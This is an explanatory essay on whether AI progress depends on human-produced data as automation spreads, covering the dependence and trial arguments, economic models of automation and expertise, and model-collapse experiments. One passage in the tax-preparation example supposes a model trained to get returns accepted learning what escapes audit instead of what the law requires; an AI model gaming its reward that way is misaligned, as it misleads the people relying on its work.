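# Can AI systems keep improving once automation has displaced the human work they learn from?

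## The two arguments and the terms they use

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote, including web pages, books, program code and answers on internet forums. People wrote very little of it to train a machine. Programmers asked one another for help, accountants explained rules to clients, and scientists published their results. Models now do part of this work. If they end up doing most of it, fewer people will produce such text, and it is not obvious what later models would learn from.

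The dependence argument is that AI progress needs new data from human work, so displacing that work slows progress. If so, automation slows further automation, and people may keep doing some kinds of work for a long time. The trial argument, made in reply, is that capable systems can keep improving by attempting tasks, checking the results and trying again. On this view, gains can continue after people have left a line of work, and might even come faster.

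### How a model learns, and from whom

Developers train a current model in stages, and people contribute something different to each.

Pretraining uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of mostly human writing. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) say that public collections range from hundreds of gigabytes to more than a hundred trillion tokens. The people who wrote the text did so for other purposes, and most received no payment for its use in training.

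Developers next fine-tune the model on examples, a much smaller set of questions with good answers. They pay people to write many of these. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article about workers who train their own replacements, describes a woman under the pseudonym Katya who worked in content marketing until AI took over much of it. She joins several hundred others on a project for the data company Mercor. They write questions a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes the answer ideal.

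In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training adjusts it towards those that score well. The score can come from people, who compare answers and mark the better one, or from an automatic checker, such as a software test that runs the code or a proof checker that goes through each step of a proof. People still have to choose the problems and build the checker, but nobody has to look at each attempt, so the model can make millions of them. Much office work has no such test. According to 凤凰网, there is no objective way to settle whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down the standards of their trades.

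### The dependence argument

Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Further gains in capability need new data.
2. The informative part of that data comes from human work.
3. Automation displaces that work, and with it the new data.
4. Machine-written data is no adequate substitute.
5. So gains slow.

The conclusion is about the rate of improvement, and doesn't imply that models get worse or stop improving. Premises 2 and 4 are less alike than they look. Premise 2 could be true of every model so far and still allow a new source to appear later, which premise 4 rules out. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 4. Its defenders usually support it by citing model collapse, the loss of rare cases and of quality when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones.

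Neha Sharma, who studies operations and information at the Wharton School, summed up the worry to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine. People say that AI systems cannot improve without human data, she said, and meanwhile "they're thinning the source that created them." She and Simin Li of Tulane University studied about 9.3 million questions posted between 2018 and 2023 on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers ask for help. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, questions on established topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined technical topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. They did not test whether AI systems need human data to improve.

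The forum lost about six familiar questions for every new kind it gained, which is mixed support for premise 3. People wrote less, but the drop was mostly in the most common questions, and a model probably learns little from yet another version of one of those. (Sharma and Li count a question as novel when its topic labels have never appeared together, which measures unfamiliarity, not difficulty.) Her less direct, longer-term concern is that routine questions bring in visitors, and a forum without visitors would not get novel questions either.

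Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, addresses premise 4 by arguing against the idea that AI systems will soon build ever better successors without outside help. He accepts that training on checkable answers explains much of the recent improvement in code and mathematics, but doubts that skill at such tasks brings whatever else a system would need to improve itself indefinitely. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, because the loop keeps amplifying what is already in it and the tasks the system selects converge. Running many copies of one model does not help much, since they have all had the same training. The loop needs varied input, and something has to produce the signal the system learns from and change that signal over time.

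Salvaggio says this is very different from having many agents work on problems that a machine can grade, though he does not call it impossible. He also cites an experiment in which models took on research questions from unpublished conference papers and the human researchers graded the results. The models managed the engineering but were bad at recognising when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. However, such an experiment only tests present agents, while premise 4 is about what any amount of machine-made data could do.

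### The trial argument

David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model. A defender of the dependence argument could start from the same point. Silver and Sutton add that imitation has a ceiling in any case, because new theorems and inventions lie outside what people have written down.

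So they accept premise 1, that further gains need a new source of data. They can also accept premise 2 as a description of the past, but they reject it as a rule for the future. They reject premise 4 altogether. On premise 3, they expect automation to displace jobs, but they list this among its social harms, and their argument doesn't depend on it.

Silver and Sutton propose a loop in which an agent acts, the environment returns a result, and training shifts the agent towards what worked. The stronger agent can then make attempts that the weaker one could not. They insist that the data must improve along with the agent, and they dismiss any fixed recipe for machine-written data because a growing model would soon outstrip it. Their chief example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand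 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

Those figures can support either argument. AlphaProof needed people's work to get started. But it needed existing proofs rather than a continuing supply, and those proofs would have remained available even if people had later lost their jobs.

Silver and Sutton want AI systems to learn from what they call grounded rewards rather than from human raters' scores. Grounded rewards are signals that come from consequences, such as exam results for a tutoring system, resting heart rate for a health assistant, or measured tensile strength for a search for new materials. A rater who judges a plan before anyone has tried it will mark down a good strategy that he fails to recognise, so the model cannot become much better than the rater. People can still provide grounded rewards, for example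 by eating a cake and reporting that it was good, but an expert's approval of the recipe beforehand does not count. Silver and Sutton also allow for users correcting the reward during training, so that a small amount of human data can guide a large amount of learning by trial and error.

That position is more moderate than "no people required". Silver's later company, Ineffable Intelligence, has taken the extreme position. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, the company uses reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Self-play in board games is the precedent, but the rules of a board game determine who has won, and few jobs have such rules.

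Both camps expect a model that learns only from its own output to deteriorate. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Nam Le (2026) reviews the known remedies for this problem, called model collapse, and observes that every one that works brings in information from outside the loop, whether from fresh human data, human curators or something that verifies correctness. The camps disagree about whether checking a model's attempts provides enough outside information to replace what people used to supply, and in how many kinds of work.

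### Stock, flow and judgement

"Human data" covers several things that automation affects differently, and a good deal of the confusion in this debate comes from running them together.

The stock is everything people have already written, recorded and built, and displacement does not erase it. If a tax adviser loses her job in 2027, her published articles stay online. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) even models data as an asset that never wears out. Developers can also get more from the same stock by choosing better training data from it. Yang and colleagues report that one project used models to filter its training text and matched or beat the best earlier result of its kind with 40% less computing.

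People also produce new data each year, and it is this flow that displacement might reduce. The flow may be too small even without displacement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. That shortage would result from how much data models need, even if no writers had been displaced, so a slowdown around that date would not by itself confirm premise 3.

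A task may still yield data after a machine takes it over. Farboodi and colleagues assume that producing anything generates data about producing it, whether labour or capital does the job. An automated tax service, for example, accumulates millions of returns and the responses to them. How informative such records are, compared with what a person would have left, is the same question disputed under premise 4.

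Human judgement of machine output is a separate kind of work, in which people grade, audit and correct the system that performs the task. Displacement can increase this work, as Katya's case shows, because firms hire displaced workers to define what a good result looks like. Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Last Mile* that it will never disappear, because standards and circumstances keep changing and someone must keep the systems in line with them. Counting only the text that people publish therefore misses part of what they contribute. This work may be hard to sustain over a longer period, because the people who now grade tax returns learned to do so by preparing them, and it is unclear where their successors would get the practice.

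### When the law changes

Whether the flow of new human work matters depends largely on whether the task changes. Suppose a model learned to prepare tax returns from decades of guides, rulings and worked examples, and most human preparers have since left the trade. If the law stays the same, their departure does the model little harm, because the old material remains correct and the model can go on learning from it.

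Suppose the legislature then rewrites the deduction for working at home. Some human writing about the new rule will appear whatever happens to preparers, since legislators must publish the statute and the tax authority will issue guidance. But without preparers, there would no longer be thousands of people working out whether a converted garage qualifies, arguing with the authority about it, and posting the answer where others can find it. The existing stock can't fill this gap, and it is full of confident explanations of a rule that no longer applies. The standards that professionals wrote for grading returns would also be out of date. Ansari and colleagues list changed legal requirements among the reasons such work recurs.

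Le has a small model that makes the contrast exact. Take a series of AI models, each trained partly on fresh human text and partly on the output of its predecessor. Let $q_t$ be the share of facts, or tax rules, that generation $t$ gets right. Let $\phi$ be the probability that fresh text supplies a given rule, $\sigma$ the probability that copying from the predecessor preserves it, and $u$ the probability that the rule changes between generations. Then

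$$q_{t+1} = \phi + (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)\,q_t .$$

The next generation has a rule right if fresh text supplies it. Failing that, its predecessor must have had it right, the copy must have kept it, and the rule must not have changed in the meantime. Setting $q_{t+1}$ equal to $q_t$ gives the level at which the series settles:

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1-(1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)} .$$

If copying is perfect ($\sigma = 1$) and the world does not change ($u = 0$), the formula gives $q^* = 1$ for any positive $\phi$, so even a small amount of fresh text is enough. If copying is still perfect but one rule in ten changes with each generation, the models settle at about 53% correct when fresh text supplies a tenth of the rules, and at about 34% when it supplies half as many. These inputs are invented for illustration, but whatever the inputs, a smaller supply of fresh text does lasting harm under perfect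 copying only if the world changes.

Le uses "fresh data" to mean text that people write about the world, but the algebra would work equally well if the data came from another source. If the tax authority rejects a return and gives its reason, and the model trains on the rejection, $\phi$ goes up just as it would if a preparer had published an article. The trial argument is that checks like this can keep $\phi$ up once people no longer do. Silver and Sutton see a changing world as support for their argument, since an agent that keeps learning from results can adapt where a fixed system cannot.

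In tax preparation, for example, software can immediately confirm that the totals agree and the form is complete, but not whether a converted garage counts as an office. The tax authority examines only some returns, perhaps years after filing, so an accepted return may simply be one that nobody checked. A model trained to get returns accepted could learn what escapes notice instead of what the law requires. Silver and Sutton acknowledge at least the problem of delay. They give the example of drug development, where trials are slow, and suggest that such waits may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

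### What would count against each argument

Some evidence that appears to favor one side would not settle the dispute. If a model proves a new theorem, a defender of the dependence argument can reply that mathematics has proof checkers and most work has no equivalent. If AI progress slows generally, the cause could be a shortage of computing power or money rather than a lack of human work to learn from.

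Steady improvement in a line of work that people have largely left, and that no program can grade, would count against the dependence argument. In the tax case, a model that learned only from the new statute, the official guidance, its own filings and the authority's responses would come to handle the awkward cases as well as a model that also had new work from human preparers. Few occupations have lost enough of their human workers for anyone to run that comparison properly yet, but researchers can approximate it by withholding recent human data from one of two otherwise similar models.

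It would count against the trial argument if ability kept rising in code and mathematics but stalled in work without a checker as new human data thinned out, and then picked up again when developers bought more human data. A stall alone could have other causes. Chan and colleagues think the key question is how widely learning from checkable attempts generalises. They think the method suits AI research well, since agents can test a change and see the result quickly, while advances in fields such as biology may have to wait for slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. The trial argument could still hold where feedback is slow, but improvement would lose much of the speed that makes the argument striking. For some years, its predictions for such fields could be hard to distinguish from those of the dependence argument.

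## Economic models of automation, data and human learning

Economists have built mathematical models of versions of both arguments. In each model, work by people or machines produces data, knowledge or skill, which affects how well later work goes. The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what machines' work produces and how long it lasts. None of the four papers discussed here estimates its key quantities from real data, so they can't show which argument is right, but they do show what would have to be true for each to hold.

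### A model in which all work produces data

Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a large number of tasks. People can do any task, and so can capital, which here means mainly computers running AI models. The data available on a task $i$ at time $t$ is

$$D_{it} = D_{i0} + \int_0^t y_{is}\,ds .$$

$D_{i0}$ is the stock of data at the start, and $y_{is}$ is the amount of the task that the economy produces at moment $s$. The integral adds up all output since the start, so every tax return anyone prepares adds one unit of data on that task.

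Data makes capital more productive, at a diminishing rate:

$$\psi_i = f_i\, D_i^{\,\eta}, \qquad 0<\eta<1 .$$

Here $\psi_i$ is how much of the task one unit of capital can do, $f_i$ measures how easily machines learn that task, and $\eta$ sets how fast the returns to data diminish. At $\eta = 0.2$, the value in most of the paper's illustrations, doubling the data raises productivity by only 15%, and doubling productivity takes 32 times the data. This relationship between data and productivity comes from the scaling laws of language models, which describe how a model's prediction error falls as its training data grows. To convert error into productivity, the authors assume that productivity is the inverse of error raised to some power, which they call a substantial assumption.

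A person's productivity never changes in the model. Firms use either people or AI for each task, whichever is cheaper, so people keep the tasks for which data is scarce.

Whether machines eventually perform every task depends on $\eta$ and on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, buyers raise their relative use of it by $\sigma$%. When $\sigma$ is low, one task is a poor substitute for another, as wiring is for design in a building. With no data spillovers, machines perform every task in the long run if $\sigma$ is at most $1/\eta$, which is 5 when $\eta = 0.2$.

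To see where the condition comes from, compare the rates at which two automated tasks gather new data (a dot marks a rate of change):

$$\frac{\dot D_i}{\dot D_j} = \left(\frac{f_i}{f_j}\right)^{\sigma}\left(\frac{D_i}{D_j}\right)^{\sigma\eta} .$$

Suppose the two tasks are equally easy to learn and the first has a 10% lead in data. If $\sigma\eta$ is 0.1, new data on the first task accumulates only 1% faster than on the second, so its lead shrinks. If $\sigma\eta$ is 1.1, new data accumulates 11% faster and the lead grows. In that case capital concentrates in a few data-rich tasks and people keep doing the rest, provided tasks also differ enough in how easily machines learn them.

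When leads shrink, automation can't stop partway. If it did, people would still do the remaining tasks, so data on those tasks would keep growing and capital would keep getting better at them. The price of capital relative to wages would stay within bounds, so a firm would eventually save money by replacing people.

### Slow automation, flat wages and explosive growth

Complete automation takes a very long time if the amount of capital is fixed. In the long run, the share of tasks that people do falls in proportion to

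$$t^{-\eta/(1-\eta)} .$$

The exponent follows from the two equations above. Data on a typical task grows at a rate proportional to output, which is roughly proportional to $D^{\eta}$, so data grows as $t^{1/(1-\eta)}$. Labour's share of tasks is inversely proportional to capital's productivity, $D^{\eta}$. At $\eta = 0.2$ the exponent is $-1/4$, so labour's share halves each time the total elapsed time grows sixteenfold. If people still did 10% of tasks after 20 years on this path, they would do 5% after about 320 years.

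The early phase can be much quicker, because it draws on data that already exists. In one simulation by Farboodi and colleagues, automation rises quickly and slows only when machines do about 95% of tasks. Machines could do the remaining tasks too, but people keep them because capital is scarce and earns more elsewhere. Since this slowdown appears even in a model where machines never run short of data, observing one would not confirm the dependence argument.

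To model data spillovers, the paper replaces a task's own data with a weighted total of data from all tasks, where the weight $W(i,j)$ measures how much data from task $j$ helps with task $i$. If every task can receive data from every other, directly or through a chain of limited length and at least some minimum strength, automation becomes complete in the very long run, whatever the value of $\sigma$. In the simulations, stronger spillovers raise the level of automation without changing its eventual pace.

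Spillovers can even delay automation. If data from programming mostly helps with more programming, capital becomes so productive there that firms have less reason to use it elsewhere, and other trades are automated later. Using the weighted total also assumes that a lot of one kind of data can make up for a lack of another. But according to an appendix, if a task needs several kinds at once, the scarcest kind limits progress on it.

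In this model, cheap machine output raises demand for the human tasks it complements, but only for a while. People do more of those tasks, and their work produces data that trains their replacements. This runs against economists' usual view that workers are safer when machines do tasks that complement theirs. When $\sigma$ is at most $1/\eta$, wages rise and then level off permanently. They grow without limit only when automation stays partial.

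Once savings can add to the stock of capital, the model produces explosive growth. More output means both more capital and more data, and each makes the other more valuable. In the version that the authors solve, with identical tasks and no spillovers, data eventually grows at least as fast as

$$\dot D = \omega D^{1+\eta},$$

where $\omega$ is a positive constant. A quantity that obeys this rule reaches infinity at a finite date. Nothing real does that, so the sensible reading is that growth keeps speeding up until it meets a limit the model leaves out, such as energy. Wages still level off. Data alone doesn't cause the explosion, which also needs ever more hardware, so this isn't self-sustaining acceleration. (Models of recursive self-improvement, in which the automated task is AI research itself, ask a different question.)

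### How much a machine's work is worth as data

Most of these results depend on the assumption, in the first equation, that a tax return prepared by software adds as much data as one prepared by an accountant. The model lets $f_i$ differ between tasks, so tax advice can yield less data than programming. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that $f_i$ might be high for a task whose results are easy to verify, because each unit of it yields data faster. But $f_i$ stays the same when a machine takes over a task from a person, so the model cannot represent a machine's tax advice as yielding less data than a person's.

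The paper thus assumes that premise 4 of the dependence argument, that machine-written data is no adequate substitute, is false. It works out what would follow if the trial argument were right about data, so it should not count as evidence for that argument. The assumption is plausible for some work. A self-driving car that brakes too late can learn from what happens next, much as it would from a recording of a human driver making the same mistake.

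The authors do address the fact that AI companies now pay lawyers, doctors and bankers to produce training data. They think this may be only a "cold start" problem, which enough paid labelling or better recording of people at work will eventually overcome. Once a machine can do the task at all, they expect ordinary production to supply the data. A footnote shows how to add this to the model. Capital produces nothing until effective data on the task reaches

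$$\left(\frac{C_i}{f_i}\right)^{1/\eta},$$

where $C_i$ is the height of the hurdle for that task. With $\eta = 0.2$, a hurdle twice as high takes 32 times as much data to clear, so a cold start could last a long time in difficult work. It also happens only once per task. If the economy keeps inventing tasks, each new one starts cold unless data from older tasks carries over. The authors say that the outcome then depends on how fast new tasks appear and how strong the spillovers are, and that when tasks appear quickly, people could remain important both for doing them and for leaving the first data on them.

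An example with invented numbers, which comes from none of the papers, shows how much rides on the equal treatment of people and machines. Suppose people do 100 units of some kind of work a year. Automation leaves them 20 units, and because machines are cheap, machines do 280. Let $\theta$ be the value of one machine unit as training data, compared with one human unit. The yearly flow of data is then

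$$20 + 280\,\theta .$$

This matches the old flow of 100 when $\theta$ is about 0.29. At $\theta = 1$, as in the paper, the flow triples to 300, and at $\theta = 0.1$ it falls to 48. Machine work can therefore be much less informative than human work without reducing the flow of data, if there is much more of it. If machines had only replaced the missing 80 units, $\theta$ would have to be 1 to keep the flow at 100.

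$\theta$ depends mostly on whether anyone or anything reveals how the work turned out. If the tax authority examines one return in ten, and the others teach the system nothing, $\theta$ might be around 0.1. It could also exceed 1, because software can log every step it takes, while a preparer's reasoning mostly goes unrecorded. $\theta$ is an average, though, and three hundred routine returns may contain nothing about the converted garage.

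A little algebra shows what a lower $\theta$ would do to the model itself. In the simplest version, with identical tasks, no spillovers and human productivity set to one, data on each task grows at the rate

$$\dot D = L + \theta K D^{\eta},$$

where $L$ is the number of workers and $K$ the stock of capital. The paper's case is $\theta = 1$. For any lower positive value, the machine term still dominates in the end, and the economy follows the same long-run path more slowly. At $\theta = 0.29$, each stage takes about three and a half times as long.

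Setting $\theta$ to zero, so that only people add data, changes more. The explosion at a finite date disappears, although growth would still speed up as long as people kept working. Automation continues, but at $\eta = 0.2$ each halving of labour's share takes 31 times as long as all the time before it, instead of 15 times. It continues because the model has no unemployment, so $L$ is constant, and people who lose one task move to another where data is scarcer and leave data there. For the dependence argument to hold, machine data must be useless and at least one other condition must be met: displaced people stop working, they move into work that leaves no usable record, or old data loses its value.

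### When good advice makes people study less

Firms in the automation model earn nothing when their data helps others, so the market gathers the wrong mix of data. If tasks are not too easily substituted, a planner would send more capital to data-poor tasks, which speeds up automation in the model's simulations. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) also starts from benefits to others that go unrewarded, but its advice is nearly the opposite because only people produce new general knowledge in its main model.

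In this model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge specific to the case. A doctor, for example, needs to know how a disease works and what symptoms the patient has. People who study a problem learn some of both. They make the effort for the specific knowledge, and the general knowledge they gain goes into a common pool. When an AI adviser supplies the specific knowledge, people study less and add less to the pool. They still decide well for a time, but their decisions eventually get worse, because knowing a patient's symptoms is useless to someone who doesn't understand the disease.

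The pool changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t} + \Sigma^2 .$$

$X_t$ is the precision of general knowledge, meaning how narrowly it locates the truth. Each of the $I$ people who share their findings puts in effort $e_t$, and $\lambda$ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. $\Sigma^2$ measures how much the world changes between periods, which makes part of the old knowledge obsolete. Effort rises with $X_t$ because facts about a case are more useful to someone who knows the field. It falls as the AI adviser becomes more accurate.

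Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point if the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward exceeds 4 and the AI's accuracy exceeds a threshold. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. If the elasticity exceeds 4 but the AI's accuracy is below the threshold, a society keeps most of its general knowledge if it starts with enough, but loses all of it if it starts below a tipping point. If effort is less elastic, general knowledge does not collapse at any given level of accuracy, although it is still lower when the AI is more accurate.

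The threshold of 4 comes from the case where little knowledge is left. The reward for effort is then proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so with elasticity $\varepsilon$ effort shrinks as $X^{\varepsilon/2}$. Change in the world destroys knowledge at a rate proportional to $X^2$, so effort fails to keep up if $\varepsilon/2$ is more than 2, which means $\varepsilon$ is more than 4. A different assumption about how precision turns into good decisions would give a different number, and the paper finds a higher threshold when people can partly separate learning about their own case from learning about the field. The paper doesn't estimate the elasticity, but it suggests that strict professional training, as in medicine, makes effort less elastic by setting a minimum.

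This result supports the dependence argument less than the word "collapse" suggests. The AI's accuracy is fixed in the equations, so the AI stays just as good at reading a particular case after people have forgotten the field. The paper's introduction states that AI models also depend on community knowledge, but the formal model has no such link. Adding one could make AI worse as people study less, consistent with the dependence argument. It could also soften the collapse, since people would have more reason to study if the AI's advice were worse.

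In an extension, the authors add a constant flow of machine-made knowledge, $m$, to the pool:

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + \lambda I e_t + m} + \Sigma^2 .$$

They accept that games, searches for algorithms and formal proofs can supply such a flow, because the system can check its answers against an objective signal. They think their main model fits better where checking is slow or costly. With any positive $m$, general knowledge can no longer fall to zero. The maximum knowledge in this model is $1/\Sigma^2$. If people contributed nothing, a machine flow equal to a tenth of that maximum would keep knowledge at 27% of it, a flow equal to the maximum would keep it at 62%, and a flow ten times the maximum would keep it at 92%.

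The trial argument fits into the same equation. Silver and Sutton would say that $m$ grows as systems become more capable, and a growing $m$ moves knowledge towards the maximum with no human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues hold $m$ constant. Much of the dispute is therefore about the size and growth of $m$. It is probably already large for mathematics and may be close to zero for the treatment of converted garages.

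A different objection is that the people in the model are all alike, and each generation lives for a single period, in which it chooses how hard to study. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that real populations include older experts whose main work is to maintain and pass on what they know. Their reward does not come from solving their own next problem, so an AI adviser does not discourage them in the same way. In the equation they would act like $m$, a flow that continues when novices stop studying, and zero would no longer be a resting point.

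The algebra is right, and it weakens the claim that knowledge could vanish altogether, but it doesn't show that the flow would be large. A few conscientious experts might keep a field at a tenth of its former level, which would seem little better than collapse to people who depend on it. The two sides also draw different policies from their models. Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately blurring the AI's advice, completely until knowledge recovers and then just enough to keep people studying. Robbins would create posts for senior practitioners to audit AI output and correct the systems that produce it. That plan needs a continuing supply of novices who go on to become senior practitioners.

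### Where future experts come from

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) examines how automation can reduce the supply of experts. A firm that automates the routine work on which junior lawyers and accountants learn their trade saves money immediately but trains fewer people who could later check the machines' work. Catalini, Hui and Wu call this problem the "Missing Junior Loop".

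In simplified notation, the stock of expertise $S$ changes at the rate

$$\dot S = a\,E^{g}\,(W + qP)^{1-g} - dS .$$

$E$ is time in education, $W$ is time doing routine work, and $P$ is time in simulated practice, such as working through invented cases. Simulation quality, $q$, runs from 0 to 1. The weight $g$ is high in fields that people can learn mostly from books and low in fields they learn by doing. The constant $a$ sets the pace of learning, and $d$ is the rate at which expertise is lost as skills fade or experts retire.

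Because the formula multiplies education by practice, more lectures can't fully make up for lost practice. As an illustration, if the two matter equally ($g = 0.5$) and automation removes 80% of routine work, expertise eventually settles at 45% of its former level. If juniors spend the freed time in simulations half as good as real work, it settles at 77%. Catalini and colleagues are hopeful about simulation because AI can produce practice cases cheaply and fit them to the learner, but somebody has to pay for practice that no client needs.

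The formula leaves out one possible source of expertise, the time people spend directing and checking machines. That time appears elsewhere in the model but adds nothing to $S$, so in the model a junior who spends five years reviewing AI-prepared returns learns nothing from it. That seems too strong, especially if the junior sees which returns the tax authority later rejects. But someone who has never prepared a return may approve whatever looks tidy. The predicted loss of future experts is coherent in theory, but its size depends heavily on how much people learn from supervising.

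Current experts face what the paper calls the "Codifier's Curse". When an expert corrects a machine's mistake, the correction becomes training data that helps machines do without the expert next time. Each expert still has reason to accept pay for this work, because another will if they refuse. In this model, human judgement therefore supplies new data, at a rate that depends on how many hours experts spend on such work and how well digital systems capture it.

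Here the dependence argument includes a delay, which the automation model lacks. Data from experts can be plentiful for years while the supply of new experts shrinks. Having machines check machines would avoid the need for experts, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker trained like the system it checks will tend to miss the same errors. Their objection is much weaker against an automatic checker, which shares no training with the model.

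### What creators have reason to produce

People who publish for a living are motivated by money as well as by interest in their subject. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) model a single AI company that gets its training data from many human creators. If the company can take their work for free and they have no other reason to make an effort, they make none. Less obviously, the researchers also claim that strong copyright would not solve the problem.

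The company is the only buyer, and to buy more from a creator it must pay that creator a higher price for every unit. Suppose a creator's work doesn't depend on anyone else's, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the company, and $h$ units cost the creator $ch^2/2$ in total. The socially best effort is $h = 1/c$, where the cost of one more unit equals its value. To get effort $h$, the company must pay $ch$ per unit, so it maximises $h - ch^2$ and buys $1/(2c)$, half the socially best effort.

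For creators who mostly follow common trends, the cut is smaller, about 21% in a large market where everyone is alike. This is because their work overlaps so much that society would not want much of it from each of them anyway. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty". It would reduce the kind of human data that a model can't get elsewhere.

Over time the model adds a feedback. A better AI system leads trend-followers to rely on it more, so their work becomes more alike and teaches the next system less. The company pays a single price per unit because it can't tell original work from the rest. When the unoriginal part is worth almost nothing to it, that price cannot rise above

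$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + N_C/N_O},$$

where $N_C$ and $N_O$ are the numbers of trend-followers and original creators at that price. With nine trend-followers for each original creator, the ceiling is a tenth of the most that a unit of original work could be worth. If original creators then leave, the model's accuracy has an upper limit however much unoriginal work it trains on, since the errors in that work are shared and don't cancel out.

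This means the dependence argument could hold even if people keep writing, because the information in human writing could fall while the amount stays the same or grows. It also complicates $\theta$, because a human-produced unit is less useful as data when the person copied most of it from a chatbot.

The result depends on the single price and on original creators leaving, which the last step assumes. The paper concedes in a footnote that a company able to recognise original work could keep paying more for it, and its creators would stay. AI companies already pay specialists far more than they pay for bulk text, so the single-price assumption fits web-scale collection better than it fits hired experts. The model also gives the company no way to generate data through trial and error. As a remedy, the paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and pays each according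 to what their work adds. It presents this as a benchmark, since the intermediary would need to know how original each creator is.

### Assumptions that someone could measure

| Model | Where new data or knowledge comes from | Does the old stock lose value? | Main effect of automation or better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farboodi and colleagues | All output, human or machine | No | More data on every task |
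| Acemoglu and colleagues | Human study; a constant machine flow in one extension | Yes | Less human study |
| Catalini and colleagues | Research and experts' corrections | Skills fade; recorded knowledge lasts | More recorded knowledge, fewer future experts |
| Dai and colleagues | Work bought from human creators | Yes | Less original human work |

The third column matters as much as the second. Maryam Farboodi co-wrote both the automation model, in which data stays useful forever, and the market model, in which it goes out of date. The papers justify these assumptions on the grounds that a system that can do a fixed task can always do it, while language and opinion keep changing. Both assumptions can be right, for different kinds of work.

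Adding wear to the simple equation for $\dot D$ shows how much depends on it. If a fraction $\delta$ of data becomes useless each year,

$$\dot D = L + \theta K D^{\eta} - \delta D .$$

With capital fixed, data now stops growing at a finite level even when machine work is as informative as human work ($\theta = 1$), and people keep a constant share of tasks indefinitely. More capital raises the level that data reaches. So even with $\theta = 1$, we should not expect the complete automation of the original model in a trade whose rules keep changing, unless investment also continues.

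Experiments could estimate several of these quantities. To estimate $\theta$ for a task, researchers could train two copies of a model, one on records of people doing the task and one on records of machines doing it, and count how many machine records give the same improvement as a hundred human ones. They would need to do this separately for routine and unusual cases, and with and without information about how the work turned out. To estimate $\delta$, they could train a model on data up to some date and test it on work from each later year. Spillovers are even simpler to estimate, by training a model on one task and testing it on another. The $\eta$ used in the automation model is harder to estimate because it requires measuring the cost of acceptable work, and prediction error is only a rough guide to that cost.

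The effects on human learning take longer to measure. Researchers can observe whether people study less when they get an AI adviser, and the fall in familiar questions on Stack Overflow is one sign that people ask each other less. But the condition for collapse depends on how people would behave in a field that had already lost most of its knowledge, and researchers have no such field to observe. A fair test of expertise would follow juniors who prepare work themselves and juniors who only review machine output, then compare how many planted errors each group catches some years later. The effect on a whole profession would take longer to appear. If a profession stopped training anyone and its expertise faded at 5% a year, it would still have about three-quarters of that expertise after six years.

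## Experiments that train models on machine-written data

Most of the evidence for premise 4, that machine-written data is not an adequate substitute for human work, comes from experiments on model collapse. Researchers train a model, have it write a new dataset, train a second model on that dataset, and continue for several generations. The outcome depends heavily on whether they keep the original data and whether anything checks the new data before they use it.

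### A bell curve copied from its own copies

Model collapse can occur without any language model. For example, it can occur when someone draws $n$ numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws $n$ more from the new curve, and keeps repeating the process, fitting each curve only to the latest numbers.

The usual way to fit the curve, maximum likelihood, chooses the centre and width that make the numbers most probable. It measures spread around the sample's own average, which lies closer to the sample than the true centre does, so the fitted curve tends to be slightly too narrow. If $v_t$ is the variance (the square of the width) in generation $t$, then on average

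$$v_{t+1} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) v_t .$$

With $n = 100$, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to about 37% of its initial value after 100 generations.

Rare cases decline much more than the variance does. Values more than three standard deviations from the centre turn up about once in 370 draws from the original curve. Once the variance has fallen to 37%, the same cutoff lies almost five standard deviations out, and values beyond it turn up less than once in a million draws. A sample of 100 will almost never contain one, so later fits are made without them. The centre also drifts, because each fit adds its own sampling error to that of earlier fits. After 100 generations it is typically off by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

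The 37% is an average over many repetitions, and a few very wide curves pull it up. In half of all repetitions, the variance ends below about 13% of its starting value. Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ fully corrects the average, but the variance of the typical curve still falls to about 36%. This happens because the variance is multiplied by a random factor each time, and factors such as 0.9 and 1.1 average 1 but multiply to 0.99. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that this matters for language models because a developer runs only one sequence of trainings, not thousands that could be averaged.

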